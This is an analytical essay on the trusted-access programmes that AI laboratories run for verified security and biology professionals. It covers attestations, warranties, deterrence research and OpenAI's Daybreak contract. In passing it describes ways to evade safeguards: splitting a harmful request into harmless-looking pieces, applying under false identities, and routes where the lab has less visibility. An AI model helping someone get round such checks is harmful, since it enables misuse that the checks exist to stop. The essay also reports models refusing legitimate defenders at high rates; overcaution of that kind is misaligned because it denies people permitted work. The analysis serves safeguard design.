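# Can attestations and liability make AI access for verified researchers and professionals trustworthy?

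## What access tiers are and what applicants claim

AI laboratories train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and the larger ones also run classifiers, separate software that blocks harmful-looking requests and answers. These safeguards hinder a lot of legitimate work in cybersecurity and biology. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google opened or enlarged programmes that let security professionals or life scientists apply, usually through an employer, for looser safeguards or a more capable model. Applicants state who they are and what they plan to do, and promise that their answers are true. How much a laboratory can rely on those answers depends on which ones anyone can check and what happens to applicants who lie.

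The programmes exist because some requests are dual-use, meaning useful for both protective and harmful purposes. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer could type that before patching a product, but so could an intruder who has copied someone else's code. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example from biology, the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine designers need the answer, and so would anyone trying to build a virus that antibodies miss.

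An AI laboratory that judges requests by their text alone will turn away some honest people and serve some dishonest ones. Serving dishonest users is a serious problem because an attacker can split a plainly harmful question into harmless-looking ones, each of which gets through. Asking users to explain their purpose in the chat helps little, since anyone can claim to work on a hospital's security team. Wybitul proposes taking context from outside the conversation, through an ID check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate, and refusing ambiguous requests by default until the user has supplied one of these.

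This proposal had not been trialed, but Wybitul estimated how often it would inconvenience users. If every question touching on pathogens required verification, about 0.85% of queries would trigger the check. For comparison, one existing set of classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5%. Most users would never notice the check, but a virologist would run into it on the first working day.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) set out much the same arrangement for cybersecurity. Most users would get a model that automatically blocks dual-use requests, and a smaller group of authenticated researchers would get more capability. According to the paper, a developer would have to build safeguards that sort requests accurately and withstand attempts to trick them, as well as a system that identifies trusted researchers and monitors what they do with the extra capability.

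### Access tiers and how they spread

An access tier is a level of model access, or of relaxed safeguards, that an AI laboratory grants only to approved users. Sometimes the laboratory keeps the same model and changes the filters around it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, but only vetted users get Mythos. Sometimes the laboratory trains a separate version to refuse less, as OpenAI did with GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

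Tiers therefore differ in how much they depend on applicants telling the truth. If filters still block the worst requests inside a tier, they also restrict someone who lied to get in. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that the company trained its biology model of the same name not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, and it names trusted access and responsible deployment as "the primary safeguard", so admitting the wrong person is a more serious mistake with this model.

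Some of the vetting is manual. In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic described users whom its staff exempted from the classifiers after reviewing their organisation's legitimacy, policy compliance and information security. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly offered select institutions a less restricted service. OpenAI piloted Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, as it reported in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The same month, OpenAI began extending its cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it offered the first version of GPT-Rosalind to qualified customers in the United States, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

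OpenAI introduced two new tiers in August, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (The Stack, *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*). It has also renamed Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak Access. Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September, and *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports more than 650 participating partners. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at about the same time and divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* followed on 5 November.

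A lab can phone each applicant if it admits only a dozen companies, but to admit thousands of people it has to rely on forms, documents and automated checks. OpenAI said in April that it aimed to automate admission decisions over time.

### Four claims in one application

Every application makes four claims: who the applicant is, what role she holds, what she will use the model for, and how well she will guard the account. The laboratories divide these claims slightly differently. OpenAI wrote in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that before widening access it has to be surer of the user's identity, the systems the work targets, and the authorisation for that work. Targets and authorisation are both part of purpose, which is useful to consider separately because checking it is so different from checking the other claims.

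Joan Pike, an invented applicant, works for a twelve-person penetration-testing firm in Leeds. Clients pay the firm to break into their systems and report how it got in. Pike wants a model that will write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), but the ordinary safeguards keep blocking her requests. On the application form, she gives her name and her firm's, and says that she is a senior tester there, that she will attack only systems whose owners have agreed to it, and that nobody else will use her login.

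An applicant's identity is easy to check. Identity verification means confirming, before granting access, that the applicant is the real person or organisation named, and a passport, a live selfie and a company register are usually enough. Wybitul put the price of a commercial ID check at under two dollars a user. People with bad intentions can pass the check too, but the laboratory will know whom to look for if they misuse their access.

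Role verification means checking that the named person holds the job, licence or affiliation claimed. Pike's certificate may appear in its issuer's public directory, and her employer can confirm her post from a company email address. The laboratory can therefore also check most of this claim beforehand, though records can be out of date. For example, a directory will show that she passed an examination in 2021 but not that she left the firm last month. Because people in certain roles usually need the tool, a verified role makes an honest purpose more likely, but it doesn't establish one.

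The laboratory can enforce part of the promise to guard an account through settings, for instance by rejecting any login without a hardware key. It cannot know in advance whether Pike will leave a session open for a colleague. That requires a later check, meaning any audit, monitoring or inspection made after access has begun, which might detect her account being used from Leeds and Lagos in the same hour. OpenAI's *Business terms* already forbid ordinary customers from sharing login credentials or reselling access. This promise matters more inside a tier, because anyone who borrows the login also gets the access that was approved for its holder.

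The remaining claim is about purpose. Suppose Pike writes that she will test a bank's payment system in March with the bank's written permission. The laboratory can ask for the letter and even call the bank, but this confirms her purpose only for that job, not for the next twenty. Once she has access, the logs record what she asked for and perhaps which machines the model contacted, but not whether the bank's permission covered a particular server or what she did with an exploit after copying it to another computer. A later check can therefore catch some misuse, especially the crude kind, but it will miss a careful person whose requests look exactly like those of her honest colleagues, so the original problem remains within the tier.

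Monitoring also can't remove the difficulty of proving that a promise was insincere. "I am employed by this firm" is true or false on the day Pike signs the form, but "I will use this only for authorised tests" is a promise about the future, which she may mean sincerely in January and no longer mean in June. To show that she lied on the form, rather than broke her word later, somebody would have to prove what she intended when she signed it.

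How much of this the laboratory can see also depends on how the customer connects. OpenAI warned in April that it may have less direct visibility into the user, the environment or the purpose when developers reach its models through third-party platforms. It also counted zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of the traffic, among the "no-visibility uses". Later checks are weakest for these customers, so a laboratory that admits them relies more on what they said when they applied.

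Providers can rely less on an applicant's stated purpose if they give the applicant less access. Anthropic argued in August that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly, and that a user who receives only finished patches or security alerts poses much less risk. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes a similar limit for hazardous biological data. Approved researchers would run their code in a secured environment, and only results that had passed a risk check could leave. Data access agreements would still bind them to public-interest projects, so the scheme would cover person and project separately, but it would not depend entirely on the researcher's word about the project. Limiting users to finished patches and alerts disadvantages people like Pike, who sells proof that a break-in is possible and has no use for a list of patches.

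### Deterring, punishing and informing

An attestation is an applicant's formal statement, sworn or unsworn, that certain facts are true. Pike can make several in a minute by ticking boxes. An attestation might deter liars from applying, make it possible to punish them afterwards, and tell honest applicants what they are agreeing to. People who defend or dismiss attestations often consider only one of these effects.

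An attestation deters a would-be liar if he reads the form, weighs the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty, and decides not to apply. This can work even if nobody is ever caught, as long as he believes he could be. Pike has a career, a professional certificate and a mortgage to lose, so he would probably think hard before lying. A ransomware gang in a country that won't extradite its members has much less to fear. Lawyers call such defendants judgment-proof, meaning they are unable to pay a court's penalty or are beyond the court's reach. Attestations, if they deter anyone, probably deter people between these extremes, such as a bored employee, a student, or a consultant tempted to try a tool on systems he has no permission to touch.

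Punishing a false claim requires the liar's real name, a statement precise enough to be plainly false, evidence that it was false, and a defendant within legal reach. By these requirements, the four claims rank in roughly the same order as before. A lie about employment is easy to state and to prove, whereas "legitimate research" is vague enough for a defendant's lawyer to dispute. A signature adds limited protection, because an attestation in a stolen name exposes only the victim of the theft to trouble. Wybitul wrote that basic identity checks would serve mainly to deter and to keep an audit trail for investigations, and punishment needs that audit trail. A laboratory can also close an account without proving a lie. For many customers that is the most likely penalty, but it does nothing for anyone they have already harmed.

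Someone also has to be responsible for how the access is used. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI, most of which offer credits or seats rather than looser safeguards. Nine stated who was eligible. Five programmes in one coding pass, and seven in another, did not state who was liable for use, including use by people the award-holder adds to the account. These counts are uncertain because AI models assisted with the coding and the two passes agreed poorly on this item. A contract may also settle what a public page leaves out. Still, the findings fit a general pattern of programmes taking more care over whom they admit than over what happens afterwards.

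One modest use of an attestation is to inform applicants of what they are allowed to do. If Pike reads the form carefully, she may learn that the bank's permission doesn't cover its software supplier, whose servers she has also been probing regularly. She can then stop, or ask. This won't deter attackers, and it works only if people read what they tick. But honest applicants presumably outnumber dishonest ones, and some of the harm a laboratory worries about will come from honest people who misjudged what they were allowed to do.

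In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI told applicants that its identification and use-case questions are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work together with its other cyber safeguards.

### Contractual promises and sworn statements

The legal consequences of a lie depend on the form of the statement. A sworn declaration is made under oath or under penalty of perjury, so a knowing lie in one can be a crime in itself. A warranty is a contractual promise that a stated fact is true, and breaking it gives the other party civil remedies, such as ending the contract or claiming damages.

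The laboratories' forms are contractual. In OpenAI's cybersecurity addendum, the customer warrants that the answers are "true and correct in all respects", and a false answer is a material breach, one serious enough to put the whole agreement at risk. The same wording appears in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which also requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI, meaning to cover its liabilities to third parties if the customer breaks the terms. Laboratories have their own reasons for wanting an indemnity. *Asymmetry by Design* predicted that fear of liability might make developers hesitate to open up dual-use capabilities at all. The biology form also has the signatory "declare and confirm" that the information is accurate, but it contains no oath and no mention of perjury. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), has them attest to security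 measures and accept terms, also without an oath or any mention of perjury.

A warranty exposes more people to liability than an oath does, but the consequences are lighter. Perjury requires a knowing lie, whereas a warranty that everything is correct "in all respects" can be breached by an honest mistake. If Pike gets her firm's registered address wrong, the firm is in breach even though nobody lied. Enforcing the warranty is also left to the laboratory, which may not want to sue a customer, while a public prosecutor handles perjury. A knowing lie on an unsworn form can still be fraud in many legal systems, but the prosecutor then has to prove more than the lie, typically that the liar meant to gain something or cause someone a loss.

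## Whether oaths and threatened penalties reduce lying

A penalty for lying on an application, whether for perjury or for breach of contract, deters only people who think they might suffer it. Economists describe the choice as a comparison. On one side is *G*, what the applicant gains by lying. On the other is *L*, what he loses if someone punishes him, multiplied by *p*, the chance that this happens. A purely calculating applicant lies when

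*G* > *p* × *L*

The chance of punishment is itself a product. The laboratory has to notice the false answer or the misuse (detection) and connect it with a real person (attribution), and then somebody has to make that person pay (enforcement). Each step depends on the one before, so

*p* = detection × attribution × enforcement

where attribution is the chance of naming the culprit once the laboratory has noticed something, and enforcement is the chance of a penalty once it has the name.

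This table uses invented figures to compare a London consultant, who wants to try a tool on systems he has no permission to test, with a ransomware gang member who applies from abroad under a stolen name. Both formally face the same penalty.

| | Consultant | Gang member |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from lying (*G*) | £10,000 | £50,000 |
| Detection | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attribution | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Enforcement | 0.50 | 0.01 |
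| Chance of punishment (*p*) | 0.135 | 0.00015 |
| Loss if punished (*L*) | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | £27,000 | £30 |

The consultant doesn't lie, because he would lose more on average than he gained. The gang member does lie, because he stands to gain £50,000 and his expected loss is only £30. Multiplying the penalty by ten would raise that loss to £300, and the penalty would have to exceed £333 million to deter him. With the original penalty, even perfect detection would raise his expected loss only to £100. Because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor, his expected loss can't exceed £2,000 while the chance of enforcement is one in a hundred, however much the laboratory spends on catching him.

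Raising the penalty also makes applying riskier for honest people. Joan Pike, the penetration tester from Leeds, has no plans to lie, but she may worry about a wrongful accusation or a mistake on the form. If she puts that risk at one in a thousand (another invented number), a tenfold penalty raises her expected cost of applying from £200 to £2,000. Heavy penalties are therefore the greatest burden for people the laboratory can find and sue, and most of those are people it wanted to admit.

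The laboratory can also reduce what the gang member gains by lying. If it closes a suspicious account within an hour, he gets an hour's use instead of a month's, and nobody needs to know his real name. He'll probably still apply, because almost any gain is worth more than £30.

*L* also has a ceiling. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed it in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Someone who can't pay a court's award in full loses only what he has, so liability beyond that amount gives him no further reason to be careful. Suppose Pike's firm has £80,000 in the bank and has promised to indemnify a laboratory. A claim for £8 million would cost the firm no more than a claim for £80,000, because either would ruin it. The employee who misused the login might lose only his job. Prison can punish people who have no money, which is an argument for sworn declarations over warranties,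 but it works only where the police can arrest them.

### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling *p* has the same effect as doubling *L*, but research on crime suggests that people respond to the two quite differently. In *Deterrence*, a review of that research, Nagin concluded that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the consequences. He too describes the certainty of punishment as a chain of probabilities, starting with the chance of apprehension and then the chance of conviction given apprehension. He sees no reason why the same increase in probability should deter equally at every link.

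Much of the older evidence on deterrence is of little use because it compares crime rates with imprisonment rates. But crime also affects how many people go to prison, and prison prevents some crime by keeping offenders locked up. Nagin relies on five studies that he thinks avoided such problems, and most of them found little evidence that longer sentences deter crime. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent deterrent effect from a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that moved gun cases to federal courts, where sentences were much longer. Lee and McCrary found that offending in Florida barely changed at 18, when defendants move from juvenile to adult courts and penalties jump. In a national survey Hjalmarsson studied, young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points at the same age, but she found no convincing change in the crimes they admitted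 to.

Harsher penalties did have some effect in California, where a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok found arrest rates about 20% lower among people with two such convictions than among similar people who had narrowly avoided the second. They also calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have.

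The largest effect came from a fairly mild threat. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found in a randomised trial that the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive for people to pay overdue court fines. Detection and attribution were close to certain, because a court already knows who owes it money and whether they have paid, but the penalty still had to be unpleasant enough to matter. Nagin interprets the five results as evidence of diminishing returns, with the move from no punishment to some punishment mattering a good deal and extra years on an already long sentence doing little or nothing.

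This suggests that a laboratory offering an access tier would gain more from getting better at noticing and identifying liars than from writing a harsher clause. Replacing a warranty with a sworn declaration mostly makes the penalty more severe. It could still help where nobody takes the contract's penalties seriously, because having a credible penalty at all seems to matter more than how harsh it is.

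Nagin's explanation for the importance of certainty fits professionals especially well. People who are caught can lose their job, their standing and their family's respect before any court rules. Suppose the consultant would lose £150,000 of his £200,000 as soon as the laboratory named him, and only the remaining £50,000 depended on enforcement. His expected loss is then 0.27 × £150,000 plus 0.135 × £50,000, or £47,250. Without any enforcement, he would still expect to lose £40,500, four times his gain. The gang member does not face the same immediate loss, because he has no employer for the laboratory to contact.

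All of this assumes that people roughly know the risk, and they may not. *Arrested Development*, a paper on deterrence theory, lists several studies that looked for a link between the actual risk of punishment and people's beliefs about it, and none found one. If that holds for applicants, a laboratory could double its monitoring without deterring anybody, because nobody outside would notice. An application form has an advantage over most policing here, since every applicant sees it just before deciding whether to lie. The laboratory can use the form to tell applicants what it checks and what happened to people it caught.

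### Why people tell the truth about their salaries

Tax authorities have tested whether such warnings work. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The authorities thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen filers in both groups. This let the researchers measure how much people had been hiding and whether an audit or a threat changed what they declared.

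Evasion depended mostly on whether a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported the income to the tax authority. It was close to zero when one had, and substantial when the authority had only the filer's word. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. A country can therefore have low overall evasion while many of its people cheat on income that only they report.

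Audits and threatening letters had significant effects on self-reported income but not on third-party-reported income, where there was little left to correct. Kleven and colleagues also tested whether people evade more when they have more to gain. A higher marginal tax rate makes each hidden krone worth more, and it increased evasion of self-reported income, but only slightly.

These results fit the *p* × *L* condition well, provided that *p* varies from one answer to the next. A salaried worker who understates her wages contradicts a figure the authority already holds, so detection is nearly certain. She is much less likely to be caught if she leaves out cash from weekend jobs. An access form also mixes answers that are easy and hard to check, because the laboratory can easily confirm Pike's post but not her purpose. If applicants behave like Danish taxpayers, most lies will be about purpose,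 and a threat to check purpose will reduce lying the most, as long as the laboratory can carry it out.

Role verification is in one way weaker than the Danish arrangement, because the employer is often the applicant. Danish employers routinely report everyone's wages to the tax authority and usually have no reason to help a worker hide part of her pay. But a small firm that wants the AI tool has an interest in confirming whatever the form requires, and a fraudster who sets up a company can write his own reference. Third-party confirmation is therefore most useful when it comes from someone who gains nothing from the access.

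### Signatures and oaths

Many people won't tell a lie that would benefit them, even when nobody could punish them for it. An attestation might therefore appeal to an applicant's conscience as well as their fear of punishment, and psychologists have spent years looking for the wording or layout that does this best.

For a while, the favourite proposal for reducing lying on forms was to have people sign a statement of honesty before filling in the form instead of afterwards. Lisa Shu and colleagues reported in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (PNAS, 2012) that people lie less when they sign first. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) describe the three experiments behind this finding in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. In the first two, students solved puzzles for money and then declared their earnings and travel costs on a mock tax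 form, which determined their pay. The experimenters knew, without telling them, how many puzzles each student had solved.

Signing at the top reportedly reduced claimed performance by 1.05 standard deviations in the first experiment, which had 101 participants in three groups, and by 0.53 in the second, which had 60 participants in two groups. Psychologists count roughly 0.2 as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one. In the third experiment, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Those who signed at the top reported about 2,400 more miles of driving, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. This looked like honesty because higher mileage tends to mean higher premiums.

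Kristal and colleagues, including all five original authors, could not reproduce the effect in six studies with 5,794 participants in total. The last study directly repeated the first student experiment with 1,235 people, enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, and found a difference in cheating of 0.04. The team also reexamined the insurance data and found that the two groups had differed by more than 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which random assignment should not produce in groups of that size. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September 2021, according to a note by Mazar (2023), one of the paper's authors.

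By then the idea had spread to governments. One local authority that worked with Whillans spent six months and $15,000 in labour trying to move a signature box. But the failed replications tested only the position of the signature, and Kristal and colleagues said they had not settled whether signing a statement is better than signing nothing.

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested whether honesty oaths reduce lying among 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in January 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty*. Participants earned an average of 49 pence by sorting numbers into odd and even, then declared their income. The experimenters took 35% of the declared amount as tax and gave it to the Red Cross. Participants who declared less kept more, and there were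 no audits or fines. One group declared their income without seeing an oath, while the rest first saw one of 21 oaths, which they could accept by ticking a box or retyping the text.

People declared 82.3% of their income on average without an oath and 86.2% with one, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased the share declared, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. This table shows the results for some of them.

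| What participants declared | Share of income declared | Participants who lied | Participants who declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% | 9.4% |
| To give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% | 8.4% |
| The same, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% | 7.2% |
| To report income from the sorting task honestly | 89.7% | 18.5% | 4.8% |
| That misreporting is forbidden, and to be honest | 89.4% | 21.5% | 4.8% |

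The oaths that worked best told people exactly what they were promising or what the rules were. More solemn language did not help, as the oath sworn on one's honour was not reliably better than no oath. Appeals to trust, empathy and the participant's good character also did little. The differences between oaths are less certain than the differences from no oath, because none of the 20 elaborate versions beat the plain one after Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The scientists who chose the oaths were also very poor at predicting which would work best.

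If these results carry over to access forms, a pledge such as "I will test only systems whose owners have given me written permission" should work better than a promise to do legitimate research. Having people retype the pledge may help a little. Retyping made no significant difference across all the oaths, but the most successful oath raised honest reporting by 12.6 points when people retyped it and by 5.0 points when they ticked a box.

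None of these oaths was a legally sworn declaration. Some of the researchers had proposed adding a punishment to the game, but the group voted against it, mainly because they could not also add it to the no-oath condition. The experiment therefore isolates the moral effect of a promise and cannot show what a perjury clause would add.

Other experiments also found that oaths reduce lying, though by different amounts. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, Jacquemet and colleagues used a game in which one player sends another a message that may be false. Offering senders a truth-telling oath to sign reduced dishonest messages from 56% to 41%. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the share of senders who were honest in both rounds more than tripled, and the statistical evidence for that increase was much stronger. The oath was also far better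 at preventing selfish lies than lies that benefited both players. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports studies in several countries and found an average effect of only 0.13 standard deviations. In one of those studies, the oath made people more dishonest.

Zickfeld and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 124 effects that found an average effect size of 0.27, or as low as 0.14 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. An honesty promise therefore probably reduces lying a little, and it takes almost no effort to add.

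The effect of an oath may fade with time. In the 21-oath experiment, people reported slightly more honestly if they took the oath right before declaring their income than if they took it before the sorting task, a few minutes earlier. An applicant for an access tier may not feel tempted until months after signing. A laboratory could repeat a short version of the promise whenever a user starts work on a new target. None of these experiments tested that, though, and Pike might well stop reading the promise within weeks.

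### Criminals and state operators

Most participants in these experiments were ordinary adults with very little at stake. In the 21-oath game, someone with average earnings could gain about 17 pence by declaring nothing. Kristal and colleagues offered more, but never above $50. A working exploit for widely used software can be worth far more, and a ticked box seems unlikely to have the same effect on someone who stands to earn a year's salary.

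The averages also don't show how oaths affected the most determined liars, those who declared nothing. The plain oath reduced their share only from 9.4% to 8.4%, while the best oaths roughly halved it. That is a good result for a tax authority, which collects more money from each person it persuades. For an AI laboratory, though, one successful attacker can do more harm than hundreds of employees who misuse their access out of boredom. Halving the number of liars may leave most of the danger if those who remain are the most capable.

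In Nagin's review, some people with long criminal records changed their behaviour when punishment was close and likely. The police could find these people and the courts could lock them up. The results are therefore a decent guide to how a fraudster living in the same country as the laboratory would behave, but not a gang member whose chance of punishment is close to zero. The gang member is in a similar position to a Danish taxpayer whose self-reported income the authorities cannot audit, but he has also given a false name.

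State operators, people who break into computers for a government, resemble the participants in these studies even less. An operator who lies on an application is doing her job, and her employer may reward her for it. The country where she lives won't arrest her for the lie and will probably protect her if another country tries to. An oath is unlikely to trouble her conscience much, since she can see the deception as a duty, and an indemnity signed by a front company costs her nothing when the company folds. If the laboratory discovers the account, though, she loses her access and the work that went into a convincing false identity. The harder that identity was to build, the more she loses, so strict checks on applicants may discourage her a little even though the threatened penalties don't.

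## OpenAI's cybersecurity programme and the contract applicants sign

OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some of its general models, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from models at all the leading laboratories. OpenAI introduced the tiers days after it postponed a forthcoming model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

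Red unlocks far more than Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which is available only through Red, completed 95.0%. By this measure, someone who gets Blue access by lying gains little extra help with the most dangerous tasks, but more with tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware. OpenAI also keeps its newest general models, GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol, under standard safeguards for Blue users.

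| | Individual, Blue | Organisation, Blue | Organisation, Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | An adult with a paid plan | An administrator of the organisation's account | The same, with separate approval |
| Check before access | Government ID | Business verification, then OpenAI's own review | The same, with a separate decision on eligibility |
| Login protection | Hardware security key | Set by the organisation | Compulsory single sign-on |
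| Cybersecurity models | None | None | GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, and GPT‑6 Cyber with further approval |

Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says some may already have it as an exception. To get Blue, an individual shows a government ID to Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

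Individuals must also register a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. The key holds a secret that nobody can copy, so a thief who tricks a user into revealing their password still can't log in. OpenAI checks the make and model of each key and rejects login secrets stored on a phone or in a password manager. It first gave existing users until 1 September to comply, then extended the deadline to 1 October.

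As Biometric Update explained, the ID check connects an account to a real person and the key protects that account at later logins. The key also makes misuse easier to attribute, because a user whose account was used to write ransomware can't so easily blame a stolen password. It does little to prevent deliberate sharing, since Pike could hand her key to a colleague.

The ID check can go wrong. OpenAI removed access from some Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and told their holders to apply again. Honest people also get turned away. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher said that OpenAI refused them even though they had passed Persona's check and Anthropic had verified them instantly. OpenAI's support staff can't override such a decision or explain the checks behind it.

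OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for organisations. Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then reviews whether the business is eligible and suitable. Any employee can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it, which makes it harder for a junior employee to apply in the firm's name without permission. Red customers must enforce single sign-on, so staff log in through their employer's system. If Pike leaves her firm, she should lose access to the model when the firm closes her work account. By default, GPT‑6 Cyber also accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses.

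In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI proposed that identity checks, legal attestations and monitoring should all increase as models become more capable or permissive. The identity checks and login controls get stricter from Blue to Red, but the contract that organisations accept does not distinguish between them.

### The enterprise addendum

The contract is an addendum to the organisation's ordinary agreement with OpenAI. The August 2026 version, which still uses the programme's old name, has six clauses. OpenAI has since moved enterprise applications into its products. Its general *Service terms*, updated on 13 November, contain no section on Daybreak.

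In the first clause, applicants warrant that every answer is correct, and a false answer is a material breach. OpenAI's ordinary business agreement already requires customers to give accurate account information, but the addendum also requires them to report material changes for as long as they use the programme. A later sentence in the same clause makes it a material breach not to report *any* answer that has gone out of date. Read literally, this would put Pike's firm in material breach if it forgot to send OpenAI a new phone number.

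The duty to report changes partly solves a problem with promises about the future. If Pike honestly describes her work in January and the firm takes up something different in June without reporting it, the firm breaches the contract, and nobody has to prove what she intended when she filled in the form.

The second and third clauses limit what the customer may do. It may use the models only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", and only through its own staff. Approved uses exclude anything that "may cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access", which is awkward for penetration testers, since an authorised test can accidentally crash a server. The third clause prohibits a list of activities, including exploitation, malware and moving from one machine to another inside a network, but makes an exception for authorised testing and research. OpenAI's current policy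 relies less on a list and defines cyber abuse as compromising a system, including dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. Authorisation is usually easier to prove than intent, because it is possible to check whether the bank gave Pike's firm written permission to test that server.

Pike's firm could have trouble even describing its work correctly. OpenAI lets customers test systems they have explicit permission to test, and it lists penetration testing among the uses for Red. But its onboarding guide allows access only for internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", and Pike's firm only sells tests to clients. OpenAI directs people with externally facing work to a separate partner programme. An honest consultancy could therefore apply to the wrong programme and make a promise it can't keep.

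Under the fourth clause, the customer may not share its approved logins or sell access to third parties without OpenAI's written consent. It is responsible for "all activities" that occur through those logins, even if they are stolen, and must report any suspected misuse immediately. A firm that discovers an employee attacking strangers' systems must therefore report him. Firms, particularly small ones, may hesitate to do so because the report could become the main evidence in a claim against them.

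The fifth clause lets OpenAI take whatever action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion", including suspending access without a refund or demanding more documents. This may be the most useful clause against dishonest customers, because OpenAI can act without proving that they lied. But honest customers could also lose a working tool in the middle of a contract, on suspicion alone.

The sixth is the indemnity, which requires the customer to cover sums payable to third parties that arise from any use of its logins in violation of the addendum, unless it is a government body that the law bars from agreeing to this. Limits on the customer's liability in the main agreement "do not apply to this TAC Addendum", which removes the cap for the whole addendum, including the warranty. This is a serious change, because business software contracts commonly cap liability at something like a year's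 fees.

### The company's promise and the signatory's statement

The person who submits the form makes a separate, milder declaration at the end that the answers are correct and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief, after proper inquiry and reasonable care. They also confirm that they have authority to sign for the company and will tell OpenAI in writing if they learn that an answer is wrong.

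Suppose the director of Pike's firm writes that all his testers hold current certificates. He has asked each of them and looked at the documents, but one document is forged. The firm has breached its warranty because the answer is false. The director's own statement, that he believed the answer and had made a reasonable effort to check it, is true. If he had asked nobody, that statement would be false even if he believed the certificates were current.

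The warranty therefore gives OpenAI the easier way to end the contract, but a prosecutor would be more interested in the director's statement and the emails showing what he had asked.

The signatory's confirmation of authority matters because a contract generally doesn't bind a company if the person who signed it had no actual or apparent authority to act for it. If a fraudster applies in the name of a real hospital, the hospital hasn't promised OpenAI anything, and an uncapped indemnity in its name is worthless. Checking that the signatory really represents the organisation therefore does more to make the contract enforceable than any wording could.

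Individual applicants promise less than organisations do. The addendum binds the organisation named on the form, while an individual accepts the Cyber Abuse Policy as well as the usage policies and terms of use that apply to everyone. OpenAI lists "legal attestations" among its controls for both individuals and organisations, but its setup instructions for individuals mention no warranty, indemnity or oath. For individuals, OpenAI relies mostly on the ID check, the key and monitoring.

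### Suing a customer who lied

To get money from an applicant who lied, OpenAI would have to show a loss. Suppose a consultant in Chicago pays $2,400 for access, falsely claiming that he has clients, and uses the model to break into a dental practice's booking system. OpenAI has received its fees and has perhaps spent a few thousand dollars investigating. The practice has lost two weeks of bookings, but it can't sue on the warranty because it isn't a party to the contract.

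OpenAI has more options against an applicant who knowingly lied than against one who made an honest mistake. It could ask a court to undo the contract, or sue for fraud. California would be a natural place to sue, since OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Courts there can add punitive damages for fraud, but they generally require some actual harm first.

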